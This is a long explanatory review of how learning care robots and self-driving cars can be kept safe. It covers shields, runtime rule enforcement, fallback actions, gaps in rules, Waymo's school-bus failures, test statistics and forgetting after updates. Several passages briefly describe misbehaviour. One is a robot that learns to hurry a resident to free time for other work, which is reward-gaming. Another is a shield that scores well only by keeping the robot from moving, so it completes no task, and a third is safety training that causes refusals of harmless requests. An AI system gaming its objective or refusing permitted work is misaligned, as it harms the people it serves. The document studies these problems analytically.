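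Replacing an action complicates the learning. In the third month of the example, the policy proposes 0.9, the robot walks at 0.8, and the resident arrives at lunch content. Engineers have to decide which speed to credit for that result. If they credit 0.9, the policy will go on proposing it, because it has no data on what happens at that speed. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will always correct the speed, but then nobody can ever remove the shield. They also consider penalising the policy for each unsafe proposal, and find that this doesn't guarantee safe behaviour without the shield either. If a technician switched the shield off for an afternoon, the robot might exceed the cap because it had never learned to keep to it.

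Sudden corrections can also make a robot jerk, as Mulkana and colleagues warn. That could unbalance someone who is holding its arm.

### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields never allow an action that could lead to a violation. The proof assumes that the model covers everything the real surroundings can do. If water ever poured into the tank at three litres a second, which the model does not allow for, the guarantee would no longer hold. Their method counts such a case as a win for the shield, because a shield only has to work in surroundings that match its model.

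The assumptions are harder to defend when the surroundings include people. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) designed a shield for robot arms that work close to people. They assume that the robot can measure a person's pose with limited error and delay, and that no part of the body moves faster than a set speed (their example is 1.6 metres per second). An object in free fall passes that speed after dropping about 13 centimetres. The people who need care robots are likely to collapse, and a resident who collapses next to the robot may exceed the assumed maximum speed.

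A shield also needs a model, which somebody has to write. According to Pranger and Könighofer, shielding is well understood in theory but has had few applications in reinforcement learning, partly because of the effort of modelling. The modeller has to know a specialised language and leave out enough detail for the software to process the model, without leaving out anything that affects safety. Their new software makes it much easier to connect a finished shield to ordinary learning programs. They demonstrate it in small grid worlds, for which the software can generate the model automatically. For a resident's flat, someone would have to write the model and include her visitors and her cat.

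A shield also does not improve the robot's perception. It relies on the same sensors as the policy, so errors like those of Waldner and colleagues' robot arm would affect the shield too.

### Enforcing duties while the robot works

A speed cap can only restrict a robot, but care also requires it to take actions, such as fetching a nurse. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, by De Sanctis and colleagues, presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that can impose such duties on a robot while it works.

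In their scenario, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre helps patients with diabetes keep to a diet and an exercise programme. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot their heart rate, activity and glucose trends. The robot has nine SLEEC rules. Under one of them, when a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they have to wait. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and tells the nurse.

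SLEEC@run.time runs beside the robot's ordinary software in a loop:

1. Monitor: it reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into conditions that the rules mention. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. Analyse: when a condition changes, it checks which rules now apply.
3. Plan: it works out what those rules require, such as alerting the nurse.
4. Execute: it turns the duty into tasks and passes them to the robot's ordinary software, which puts them ahead of whatever it had planned.

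That ordinary software can be of any kind, including software that learns. A robot could learn how to encourage a particular patient, while the rules determine when encouragement must stop. De Sanctis and colleagues did not test this combination, because the robots in their experiments were not learning.

They did test whether the system applies its rules correctly. A program generated 750 sets of conditions at random, and the system enforced the expected duty in every case. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and never more than 104, to get from a condition to a duty. In 76 milliseconds, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second covers about six centimetres. That delay hardly matters when the duty is to call a nurse, but it is too long to protect a face from a moving arm. Mulkana and colleagues' shield corrects the arm's speed every four milliseconds, so a care robot would probably need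 a fast shield for physical contact and a slower system for everything else.

In these tests, the system received simulated input that the patient had stopped exercising or was distressed, so the results don't show whether a robot could detect either condition itself. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one of the rules on a real humanoid robot, ARI, but that version can't yet handle time limits. One rule needs them because it gives the robot five minutes to wake a sleeping patient before alerting the nurse.

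Nor does a perfect score mean that the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. The rule about waking patients shows the difference. If a patient isn't ready at mealtime, the robot reminds them to eat, with these exceptions:

```
unless asleep                   -> wake them gently within 5 minutes,
                                   otherwise alert the nurse
unless in REM sleep             -> let them sleep and inform the nurse
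unless at risk of hypoglycaemia -> alert the nurse
```

(REM sleep is the stage in which people dream most, and hypoglycaemia is dangerously low blood sugar.) SLEEC@run.time uses Troquard and colleagues' reading of "unless", under which a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. The last line therefore protects only patients in REM sleep. If a patient at the same risk is in deep sleep, the robot tries to wake them gently, and the nurse hears about it only if that fails. Probably nobody intended this, but a robot that behaved this way would pass the test.

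People are better placed to find such problems. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts in turn and revised the rules as they went. The first expert pointed out that the rules missed the case of a patient who keeps exercising but complains of being tired. The new rule has the robot encourage the patient, or do nothing if the patient has said they prefer to exercise in silence. All four experts were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules. A patient might have asked why the robot never suggests a rest.

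An administrator can upload a team's new rule while the robot is working. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) propose another method, writing SLEEC rules in a style of programming that lets a robot switch sets of behaviour on and off as its circumstances change.

A more ambitious idea is for the robot itself to respond when the norms around it change. Calinescu and colleagues point to 2025 work by Partis and colleagues on norm-aware workflow adaptation, where a workflow is the series of tasks a robot carries out to reach a goal. If a robot can rearrange that series, or write new code for it while working, checking the original plan before deployment is not enough, and the rules must also apply to each new plan. If a resident started to observe a fast, for example, such a robot would notice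 and reorganise its day around the new mealtimes. Calinescu and colleagues think it would have to detect signs that a norm had changed, which is itself difficult, and then adapt without losing the guarantees its makers had established. They list this as an unsolved problem.

### Stop, ask or hand over

When a robot reaches one of its limits, it needs a replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer let the user of their software choose that action, and suggest braking or doing nothing as simple options.

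Thumm and colleagues' shield is software that checks each small movement before the robot makes it, together with a full braking manoeuvre after it. If the whole sequence is safe, the robot makes the movement. If not, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. A robot that starts from a standstill therefore always has a verified way to stop.

But stopping can leave a person in danger. If the arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, stopping keeps the hand trapped. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which people could safely take up to 20 times more force when they were free to move away than when the robot had clamped them. Their shield slows the arm so that the first impact doesn't injure anyone, but engineers would have to add another response to release the hand.

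Stopping partway through a lift can be dangerous. Suppose a robot is moving a resident from her bed to a wheelchair when the load on one of its arms passes the limit. If the robot freezes, she is left hanging in the air, perhaps in pain or slipping. In the first few seconds, the safest response is probably to lower her back onto the bed, and near the end it is probably to finish the transfer. The safe states for a lift are those in which the bed or the chair holds her whole weight.

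A lift is like the water tank's valve, because the robot can't end it at the moment something goes wrong. Most of the shield's restrictions therefore have to apply before the lift begins. The shield should prevent the robot from starting unless the battery, the clear floor and the resident's weight would let it reach the bed or the chair from any point in the lift. If something happens that the model didn't include, such as a torn sling, there may be no action left under the risk threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the least risky action available, which is a better default than freezing as long as the model can identify that action.

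New duties raise the same difficulty. De Sanctis and colleagues note that a robot can safely change what it is doing only from a stable state, which engineers call quiescent. A robot holding someone in the air isn't in a stable state, so it may have to finish the transfer before it takes up a new duty, though it could call for a nurse in the meantime.

Asking works better when there is time. If a patient in the rehabilitation centre stops exercising and encouragement doesn't help, the robot asks on its screen whether they want to rest, stop or continue. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) studies how a person and a machine can settle a conflict between norms together. In its medication example, what the machine should do depends on how urgent the medicine is. A robot has less time to discuss a refusal when the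 drug is more urgent.

A robot can hand over to a person only if it detects that something is wrong. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a supervising layer that checks a robot's actions before and during a task, tries to recover when something goes wrong, and lets a person take control. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed in the middle of a task, robots without the layer always carried on unsafely. The layer reduced this to 22.2% of the time, which is a large improvement but still leaves cases where the robot should have changed course or a person should have stepped in.

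Somebody must also be available to take over. If the nearest nurse is two minutes away, the robot needs a way to hold the resident safely for that long. In a private home at night, the only person available may be a remote operator, who could talk to the resident and steer the robot but could not catch her if she fell.

### Foreseeing the limits

Critics of this approach can object that if designers can't foresee everything a robot will meet, they can't foresee every limit it will need either. De Sanctis and colleagues partly concede this. When their rules fail to cover something, the robot may behave unacceptably with no rule to correct it, and it took an outsider to notice that they had forgotten to account for a patient being tired.

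The best reply is that a few broad limits are easier to foresee than every interaction. A designer who caps the force of an arm doesn't have to imagine why it might press too hard. The cap works whether the cause is a faulty camera or a bad habit the robot picked up from an impatient relative. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly point out that the effort of computing a shield depends on the requirement and a very abstract model, however complicated the rest of the robot's world is.

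The reply is convincing for bodily harm, because most injuries involve too much force or speed, or too little distance. Even there, a broad limit can cause harm. A robot that may never exceed 0.8 metres per second will keep to that limit even in a corridor filling with smoke. Its makers could add an exception for fires, but they would then be working out exceptions one at a time again, as people do when they write SLEEC rules.

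Broad limits are much less useful for the rest of a robot's conduct. A robot can stay within every cap on force and speed and still walk in on someone in the bath, or tell her daughter something she wanted kept private. It could also learn to hurry her to lunch at exactly 0.8 metres per second every day, because quicker walks leave it more time for other work. To prevent these things, its makers need rules about bathrooms, secrets and hurrying. The more of these rules they write, the less the robot has left to learn, and the more their approach depends on having foreseen the right situations.

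## Can designers foresee the situations that matter?

The mathematician Alan Turing doubted that anyone could write rules of conduct for every circumstance. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he imagined a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones, and asked "what if by some fault both appear together?" The driver might decide that stopping is safest, but that decision could cause a new difficulty later.

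Turing was answering critics who argued that people could not be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. He agreed that no set of rules could do this, but he rejected their conclusion. A machine can behave sensibly without a written rule for every occasion. Later in the paper, he proposed building a simple machine and teaching it as one would teach a child.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why laws also leave some cases unsettled. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly applies to cars, but it's unclear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty open texture, a term that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had used for language in general. Hart thought it arises because lawmakers can't know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and because they haven't decided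 what they want in cases they never pictured. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they never chose between quiet and the pleasure of children in toy cars.

The second cause is harder for a care robot to handle. Suppose a care home forbids robots to enter bedrooms at night so residents can sleep. One night a resident who can't sleep asks the robot in the corridor to come in and keep her company. Better sensors won't help the robot decide whether the rule applies to her, because the people who wrote it never weighed company against quiet.

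Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes made a similar argument about software in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded* (2014). The European Union was then drafting a data protection law that would require companies to build privacy into their systems. Koops and Leenes argued that companies should not take this as an order to program the legal rules into a system so that it complies automatically. They thought fostering the right attitude in the people who design and run these systems would be more productive. For example, a care robot's software can easily delete video of a fall after 30 days, but it can't determine whether the home had a good enough reason to keep the video that long.

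At about the same time, Leenes and Lucivero were arguing that designers should build norms into robots. The two positions are compatible because keeping a hospital robot out of a mourners' room takes one norm for one kind of case, while complying with privacy law means weighing purposes and interests every time someone uses the data.

Lawmakers often leave rules open on purpose. According to Leenes and colleagues, a law that avoids naming particular technologies lasts longer, but people may be less certain what it requires. Whoever writes a robot's rules faces the same dilemma. A rule such as "Treat residents with respect" will not go out of date, but the robot has no sensor that can measure respect.

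### Gaps that a robot can notice

These arguments show that no rule set will be complete, but an incomplete one may still be good enough. Every care home runs on an incomplete handbook. What matters is how often the robot meets a gap in its rules, how much harm follows, and whether the robot notices. If it can call a nurse whenever it notices a gap, most of the harm comes from the gaps it misses:

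```
harm per year ≈ gaps met per year × share it fails to notice
                × average harm when it fails to notice
```

Suppose one robot meets 100 gaps in its rules a year and notices 95 of them, while another has more thorough rules, meets only 20 gaps and notices none. The first robot misses 5 gaps and the second misses 20. If each missed gap causes the same harm on average, the robot with the more thorough rules does four times as much harm.

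Software can detect a gap in a robot's rules when two rules give opposite instructions, as when a traffic light shows red and green together. A gap is harder to detect when no rule applies, because that is also true most of the time when nothing is wrong. A care robot that called a nurse whenever it had no rule to follow would make constant unnecessary calls.

The worst gap is a missing exception, because the robot applies its rule correctly and still does the wrong thing. ALMI's first fall rule had this gap because it made no exception for an unconscious resident.

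### What checking finds

Designers can look for such gaps before deployment. Feng and colleagues ran their whole-set checker on the rules for nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot, a drone that looks for diseased trees and a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, had written 233 rules and then met to review them by hand. The checker still found these flaws:

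| Flaw | Number found |
| --- | --- |
| Rules that conflict in particular circumstances | 20 |
| Rules that other rules make redundant | 8 |
| Rules that stop the system from doing its job | 2 |
| Rules that allow something people wanted to prevent | 38 |

That makes 68 flaws, or about two for every seven rules, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 62. There were also six false alarms, because people had stated their concerns too broadly. The rules for the two care robots had fairly few flaws. ALMI's 39 rules had three conflicts and one gap, and the dressing robot's 31 rules had one conflict and one gap.

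Careful people could miss these conflicts because each one arose only when two or three measures, out of 20 or more, had particular values. Few readers could keep track of so many combinations, but the software checked each system in under a minute.

Each of the 38 gaps was a failure to prevent something that people had already listed as a concern, so the count doesn't measure how many situations were missing from the list. Discussing the checker's results did prompt people to consider more cases, and 60% of their repairs consisted of adding a rule.

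The people who wrote the rules and judged which flaws were real were co-authors of the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from those who built the checker. Kolyakov and colleagues later improved the tool and collected feedback from eight people, but they were studying how well it served its users. No independent group seems to have repeated the count on other rule sets.

### What designers missed in care homes

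Field studies give a better idea of the situations designers miss. In *Inside Japan's long experiment in automating elder care* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright described three robots at a Japanese care home. Staff stopped using Hug, a lifting machine, after a few days. Wheeling it from room to room took time they could have spent with residents, and it could lift only a few of them comfortably.

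Residents and staff liked Paro, a furry robot seal, much better. But one resident kept trying to remove its fur, and another grew so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Staff ended up supervising its use. Pepper, a humanoid, was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a care worker stood beside it, copied its movements and repeated its instructions.

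These robots could cause trouble without breaking any rule. A designer could have written every norm about consent and privacy correctly and still not have foreseen that a robot meant to save work would create more of it. The problems came up in ordinary use within days or weeks, and care workers noticed them, but the robots had no way to detect them.

A robot that has worked well on one ward may still surprise people on the next. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, studied a delivery robot in a hospital. Staff on the post-partum units fitted it into their work, but staff on the medical units, where clutter blocked its path and people had little patience for interruptions, resented it.

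Designers could have foreseen some of this in general terms. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on social robots in health care, education and homes. Its list of concerns includes users who become emotionally dependent on a robot and users who mistreat one, which covers both residents who caused difficulties with Paro. A team with that list could have asked what should happen if someone would not give the seal back at mealtimes, but it probably wouldn't have anticipated the problem with the fur.

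Abbo and colleagues argue that some values emerge only as people and robots interact, and that these values change over time. They also found that all 43 papers came from researchers working in North America or Western Europe. Designers who rely on that literature may foresee less about a care home in Osaka or Lagos. Calinescu and colleagues accept that people working on a new kind of AI agent often lack the experience to identify everything its conduct may involve. They recommend starting from existing ethical frameworks, standards and laws.

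Other surprises come from outside the home. In 2024 Australia's ABC News reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the robots' speakers. No rule about how a vacuum cleaner should treat its owner would have helped, because someone else was in control. Months earlier, security researchers outside the company had foreseen the danger and publicly described a weakness in the robot's PIN protection, but the robots were still vulnerable when the attacks happened.

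### Waymo and the school buses

The best-documented recent failure involves school buses, which every designer of a self-driving car should have expected the car to meet. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights stop. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, began to stop or slow down for school buses and then drive past them while the lights were still flashing.

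| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo begins releasing software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend |
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car in Atlanta drives round a stopped school bus |
| 17 October 2025 | The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo reports a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles |
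| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a bus that is picking up children |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped, and then turned across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. It then drove past the bus's extended stop sign. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report.

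Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August software changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The fix prevented the feature from overriding the requirement to remain stopped.

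Both aims are reasonable. Drivers sometimes have to bend one rule to respect another. In an example from WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a car stuck behind a parked delivery truck has to cross a double yellow line or hold up the traffic behind it, and Waymo's cars now cross the line.

But the two aims could clash, as ALMI's rules about falls and fires could, because one required the car to move and the other required it to stay. If Waymo's engineers had written both as formal rules, a program that checks rules in pairs would probably have found the conflict. The engineers might still have thought it too unlikely to matter, because the cars caused no known trouble of this kind until the new software changed their predictions.

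The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

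By Waymo's account, the cars in the autumn recognised that they were waiting for a school bus but then gave priority to the wrong aim because of a mistaken prediction, which is mainly a failure of interpretation. In January, perception failed twice, because the car could not tell whether the signals were active and the person it asked got the answer wrong. The car had detected its own uncertainty and asked for help, as a good care robot should, but that didn't protect the children.

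Waymo's designers had clearly foreseen that their cars would meet school buses. But they had evidently not foreseen that changing one part of the software would make two existing aims conflict, or had not tested for it well enough. Wendy Ju, an expert on human-robot interaction, told The Verge that it's hard to know what to design around without some understanding of everything that might happen. That is true of many situations, but designers could anticipate stopped school buses because the driving manual covers them.

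The recall report may not explain everything. Ekbatani's School Transportation News article, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), reports 24 violations in Austin by January. Two or three of them came after a four-hour test in December, for which the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, and that the agency has yet to determine why. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

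The fault occurred rarely. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week. That is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles, though mileage is a poor measure here because most miles involve no school bus. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, but it could have killed a child, and every car in the fleet had it.

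Pickford, an Austin school official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning." Waymo paid its tickets on time, but its cars kept illegally passing buses.

### Whether people agree on the rules

Foreseeing a situation doesn't help much if people can't agree on what the robot should do in it. Vanderelst and Willems (2020), in *Can We Agree on What Robots Should be Allowed to Do?*, tested whether a survey could settle what a care robot should do. Acting as the robot's developers, they chose the case of a patient who does not comply with care and asked potential users how acceptable various responses would be, including some that might infringe the patient's autonomy or privacy.

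Vanderelst and Willems concluded that the method was promising and cheap, and that it let them select behaviour for their imaginary robot. This is encouraging for people who want to write rules in advance, because it suggests that developers need not wait for philosophers to agree on a theory. A survey is also easier for outsiders to examine than the judgement of a few engineers.

But the respondents had never lived with the robot and were judging it in a situation the researchers had described. They might have answered differently after a month of its reminders. Even if 90% of people accept a response, a home with 40 residents would probably have about four who don't. Like Feng and colleagues' checker, a survey can also cover only cases that somebody has already thought of.

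### How much anticipation is enough

Safety engineers can never prove that they have foreseen every hazardous situation, so they have to decide when to stop looking. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design or sensors are not good enough for the situation. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers redesign the system to deal with known hazards, and search for unknown ones by testing and by monitoring vehicles in use. They aim to reduce both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

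This gives designers of care robots a more reasonable target than a complete set of rules. They can show that each known hazard has a rule or a limit, and that the rules pass the checks. They also need some estimate of how many hazards remain unknown.

Turing helped to provide one. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that he credited to Turing, for estimating how likely the next observation is to be of a kind nobody has seen before:

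```
chance that the next case is a new kind
    ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all cases seen so far
```

Suppose a maker tests its robot in ten homes, records 2,000 encounters with residents and sorts them into kinds. If 40 kinds have come up exactly once, the next encounter has about a 2% chance of being of a new kind. A robot with 50 encounters a day would then meet a new kind about once a day. If the maker continues to 20,000 encounters and only 20 kinds have come up exactly once, the chance falls to about 0.1%, or a new kind about every 20 days.

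A maker could agree beforehand to keep testing until this figure falls below a set threshold. It would still have to justify how it sorted the encounters, since broad categories make new encounters look familiar. The estimate also assumes that later homes will resemble the ten in the trial, and Mutlu and Forlizzi's hospital study shows that this kind of assumption can fail badly even within one building.

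Most new situations will be harmless, so serious harm needs a separate estimate. If the chance of serious harm in each encounter is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After a trial of 20,000 encounters without serious harm, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the risk is below about one in 6,700 per encounter. If the risk were that high, a robot with 50 encounters a day would seriously harm someone about every four months, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would do so about 75 times a day.

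No affordable trial can rule out rare disasters in a large fleet. For the worst harms, designers have to rely more on force limits, verified ways to stop and small initial deployments than on foreseeing every cause.

Designers also need to decide in advance what would make them stop. Calinescu and colleagues' process can end in cancellation before deployment, but a maker needs a similar test for a robot already in use. The maker can respond by restricting the robot's use rather than withdrawing it. When Waymo's cars proved able to drive into standing water, the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on a fix, as NHTSA recorded. It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's notice of another 2026 recall.

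In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports that the freeway problem came back. Waymo counted 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, and has taken its cars off freeways nationwide. California had already banned them from its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. The other recall that day was for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. This resembles Prakken's example of an official whose order overrides the ordinary rules.

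Waymo was less willing to hold its cars back around school buses. The Austin school district asked it to keep them off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused. The two sides had not agreed on a number of violations that would trigger a pause, so the cars kept driving while they argued about it.

A care home could settle this in its contract. For example, if the robot misreads a refusal twice in a month, it might stop helping people dress until the maker finds the cause, but continue bringing tea. The home would need enough staff to take over the dressing at short notice, which may be the hardest condition to meet. The contract should also require new tests after a software update, because an estimate from a trial applies only to the software the robots were running at the time. Waymo traced its fault to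 a new software release.

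## Can a robot that keeps changing be shown to be safe and lawful?

Suppose ALMI passes all its makers' checks, and a week later they retrain its fall detector on new recordings. The formal proof that its control software obeys the rules still holds, because the proof never covered the detector. But the detector's error rate was measured on the old version. The new version may be better on average and still miss falls beside the bed that the old one detected. The makers could test it again, so the practical question is how much testing each change needs and whether anyone can afford it.

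### How many trials an update needs

The earlier calculation for serious harm works for any kind of failure. To be 95% confident that a robot fails in less than a proportion *p* of trials, testers need about 3 ÷ *p* trials in a row without a failure. The times in this table assume that one test robot runs two-minute trials day and night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time on one robot |
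| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 6 weeks |

A maker that updates its robot every week could barely manage the second row, which would take about 156,000 trials a year. The third row would need six robots working without a break. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed for the one-in-1,000 limit from about 3,000 to about 4,700. A version whose true failure rate is one in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of passing, so if every weekly update were that bad, two or three a year would reach people's homes.

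Published experiments are much smaller than this. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 120 trials of each final policy, and the best policy failed only once. Even that excellent result is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4%. A care robot that failed in 4% of its 50 daily encounters would fail twice a day.

Automatic testing helps. *AutoEval* (2025) describes stations where physical robots test policies around the clock, with a 20-minute rest every six hours to let the motors cool. However, the software that judged whether a trial succeeded was right about 96% of the time, so it couldn't confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000 unless people checked its results. The tasks involved a drawer and a sink, whereas testing whether a robot respects a refusal would require somebody to refuse 3,000 times, or a convincing simulation of a person refusing.

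### Losing old skills and safe habits

Retesting old skills matters partly because further training can erase them, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this on two physical robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They trained one policy on five tasks that each used one arm, one task after another, and scored it out of 100 on each, with partial credit for completed steps.

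| Task, in training order | Policy trained on this task alone | One policy after all five tasks | The same, with old examples mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack bowls | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Press a button | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Fold a towel | 52.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 |
| Push a box | 85.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Testing only the newest task would have given a score of 85 and would not have revealed the problem. The last column shows the effect of experience replay, in which engineers keep some examples of earlier tasks and mix them into later training. Results were similar for five two-armed tasks, which averaged 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it. But when the researchers alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, the same amount of replay no longer kept the two-armed skills from decaying, so they had to replay more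 old examples, especially two-armed ones.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results, though only from simulation. Large models already trained on a lot of other data forgot fairly little, even when engineers replayed only 2% of the old examples, and a little retraining quickly restored skills they seemed to have lost. Without replay, they too forgot a lot.

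Replaying old examples to preserve a robot's skills raises a privacy problem in a home, where the examples may be recordings of someone being dressed or fed. If a privacy rule required these recordings to be deleted after 30 days, the robot would lose the examples it needs to keep its skills. The maker could instead replay demonstrations staged on its own premises, but those would not preserve what the robot had learned about a particular resident.

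A robot that keeps learning can also lose safe habits. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how further training on harmless examples can weaken a language model's earlier safety training. Adding more safety examples doesn't always fix this, and too many can make the model refuse harmless requests.

A related problem is that a robot that gets better at a safe task can also get better at a dangerous one that needs the same movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of tasks, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. As policies trained only on the safe tasks got better at them, they also got better at the dangerous ones, and the same problem appeared on a physical arm. Policies trained with added examples of refusal could still be confused when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

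The policies may never have learned to refuse, so this isn't quite forgetting. A clumsy robot can therefore pass a safety test by dropping the power bank on its way to the stove, then fail the same test after an update improves its grip. Testers need to check each new skill with a task that uses it dangerously.

### Learning from bad teaching

A carer can complete a task successfully and still teach it badly to a robot. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, reports an experiment in which policies for physical robots learned to move blocks from sets of 100 demonstrations. In the worst set, 80 demonstrations contained pauses and detours. The policy trained on that set kept about 90% of the extra distance and took 32.6 seconds, compared with 25.3 for a policy trained on clean demonstrations. Similarly, a relative with a stiff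 shoulder who guides a care robot's arm the long way round may teach it to take that route.

In another experiment, the robot had to pick up a block with whichever hand was nearer, but the block started outside its cameras' view. When the teacher could see the block and reached for it directly, the resulting policy picked the correct hand in half of 30 trials, no better than chance. When the teacher first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly every time. The same thing could easily happen in care if a nurse hears at the morning handover that a resident's left arm is sore and starts with the other sleeve. The robot will record her movement without the reason for it.

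Software can correct some mistakes in a teacher's demonstrations. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents a method that looks for a simple pattern behind the demonstrations and adjusts the individual actions to fit it. A robot arm trained this way hit a puck every time, even though its teacher had sometimes missed. The method should help with occasional slips, but it wouldn't help on the ward where every carer wedges the fire doors open, because it would take that shared mistake as the pattern to follow.

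### Drift over long use

A robot's body changes with use. *Physical AI* mentions gripping pads that wear, camera mounts that shift and motors that heat up. It warns that retraining on every deviation can teach a policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine. The robot's scores would then recover while a camera mount that needed tightening continued to loosen.

Small physical errors can make a policy fail. When the Maniformer team ran a policy on a robot whose joint sensors had a different zero point from those on the robot that supplied the training data, all 30 trials failed. Checking the joint readings in a standard pose would catch that fault before the robot started work. Wear can be slow, however. The *AutoEval* stations gave similar results two months apart, with only light scratches on the drawer.

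There is much less evidence on how a policy's behaviour changes over months of learning. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built small robots that learn to play video games by moving a real joystick, and ran them for weeks without mechanical failure. But each policy in their main experiments learned for only about six hours, and the robots did not have to adapt to changes in a person's preferences or health.

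### Testing before release

Software engineers use regression tests, which repeat old tests on every new version, to catch lost abilities. *Physical AI* recommends testing a revised policy in new physical trials that cover the conditions that caused the failure, tasks the robot used to do well, and the normal range of variation. For a care robot, these trials would include staged falls and refusals, and carers, lawyers and residents would agree beforehand on how the robot should respond.

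Such tests can show only that a robot did what its assessors think the law requires in the scenes they staged. The assessors could still be wrong about the law, and if the law changes, some of the expected responses will have to change too.

A robot can score well overall and still have lost an ability. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), a higher score on the selected tests did not show that programs that had worked earlier would still work. One of those programs placed a mug for coffee. When the researchers replayed it from the same starting point, it succeeded once they bypassed a single stopping check.

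The tests also have to measure whether the robot is still useful. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem with its own safety shield. The shield removed at least 98% of safety violations in five of six simulated tasks, but mostly by stopping the robot from moving, and the robot completed none of the tasks.

Quicker checks can narrow down which versions to test fully. Engineers often compare a new policy's predicted movements with recorded demonstrations and average the errors. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) point out in *RACE* that this treats recoverable and unrecoverable deviations alike, so it may rank versions in the wrong order. The rankings from their own score agreed with success on physical robots. But the top-ranked version may still fail too often for a care home.

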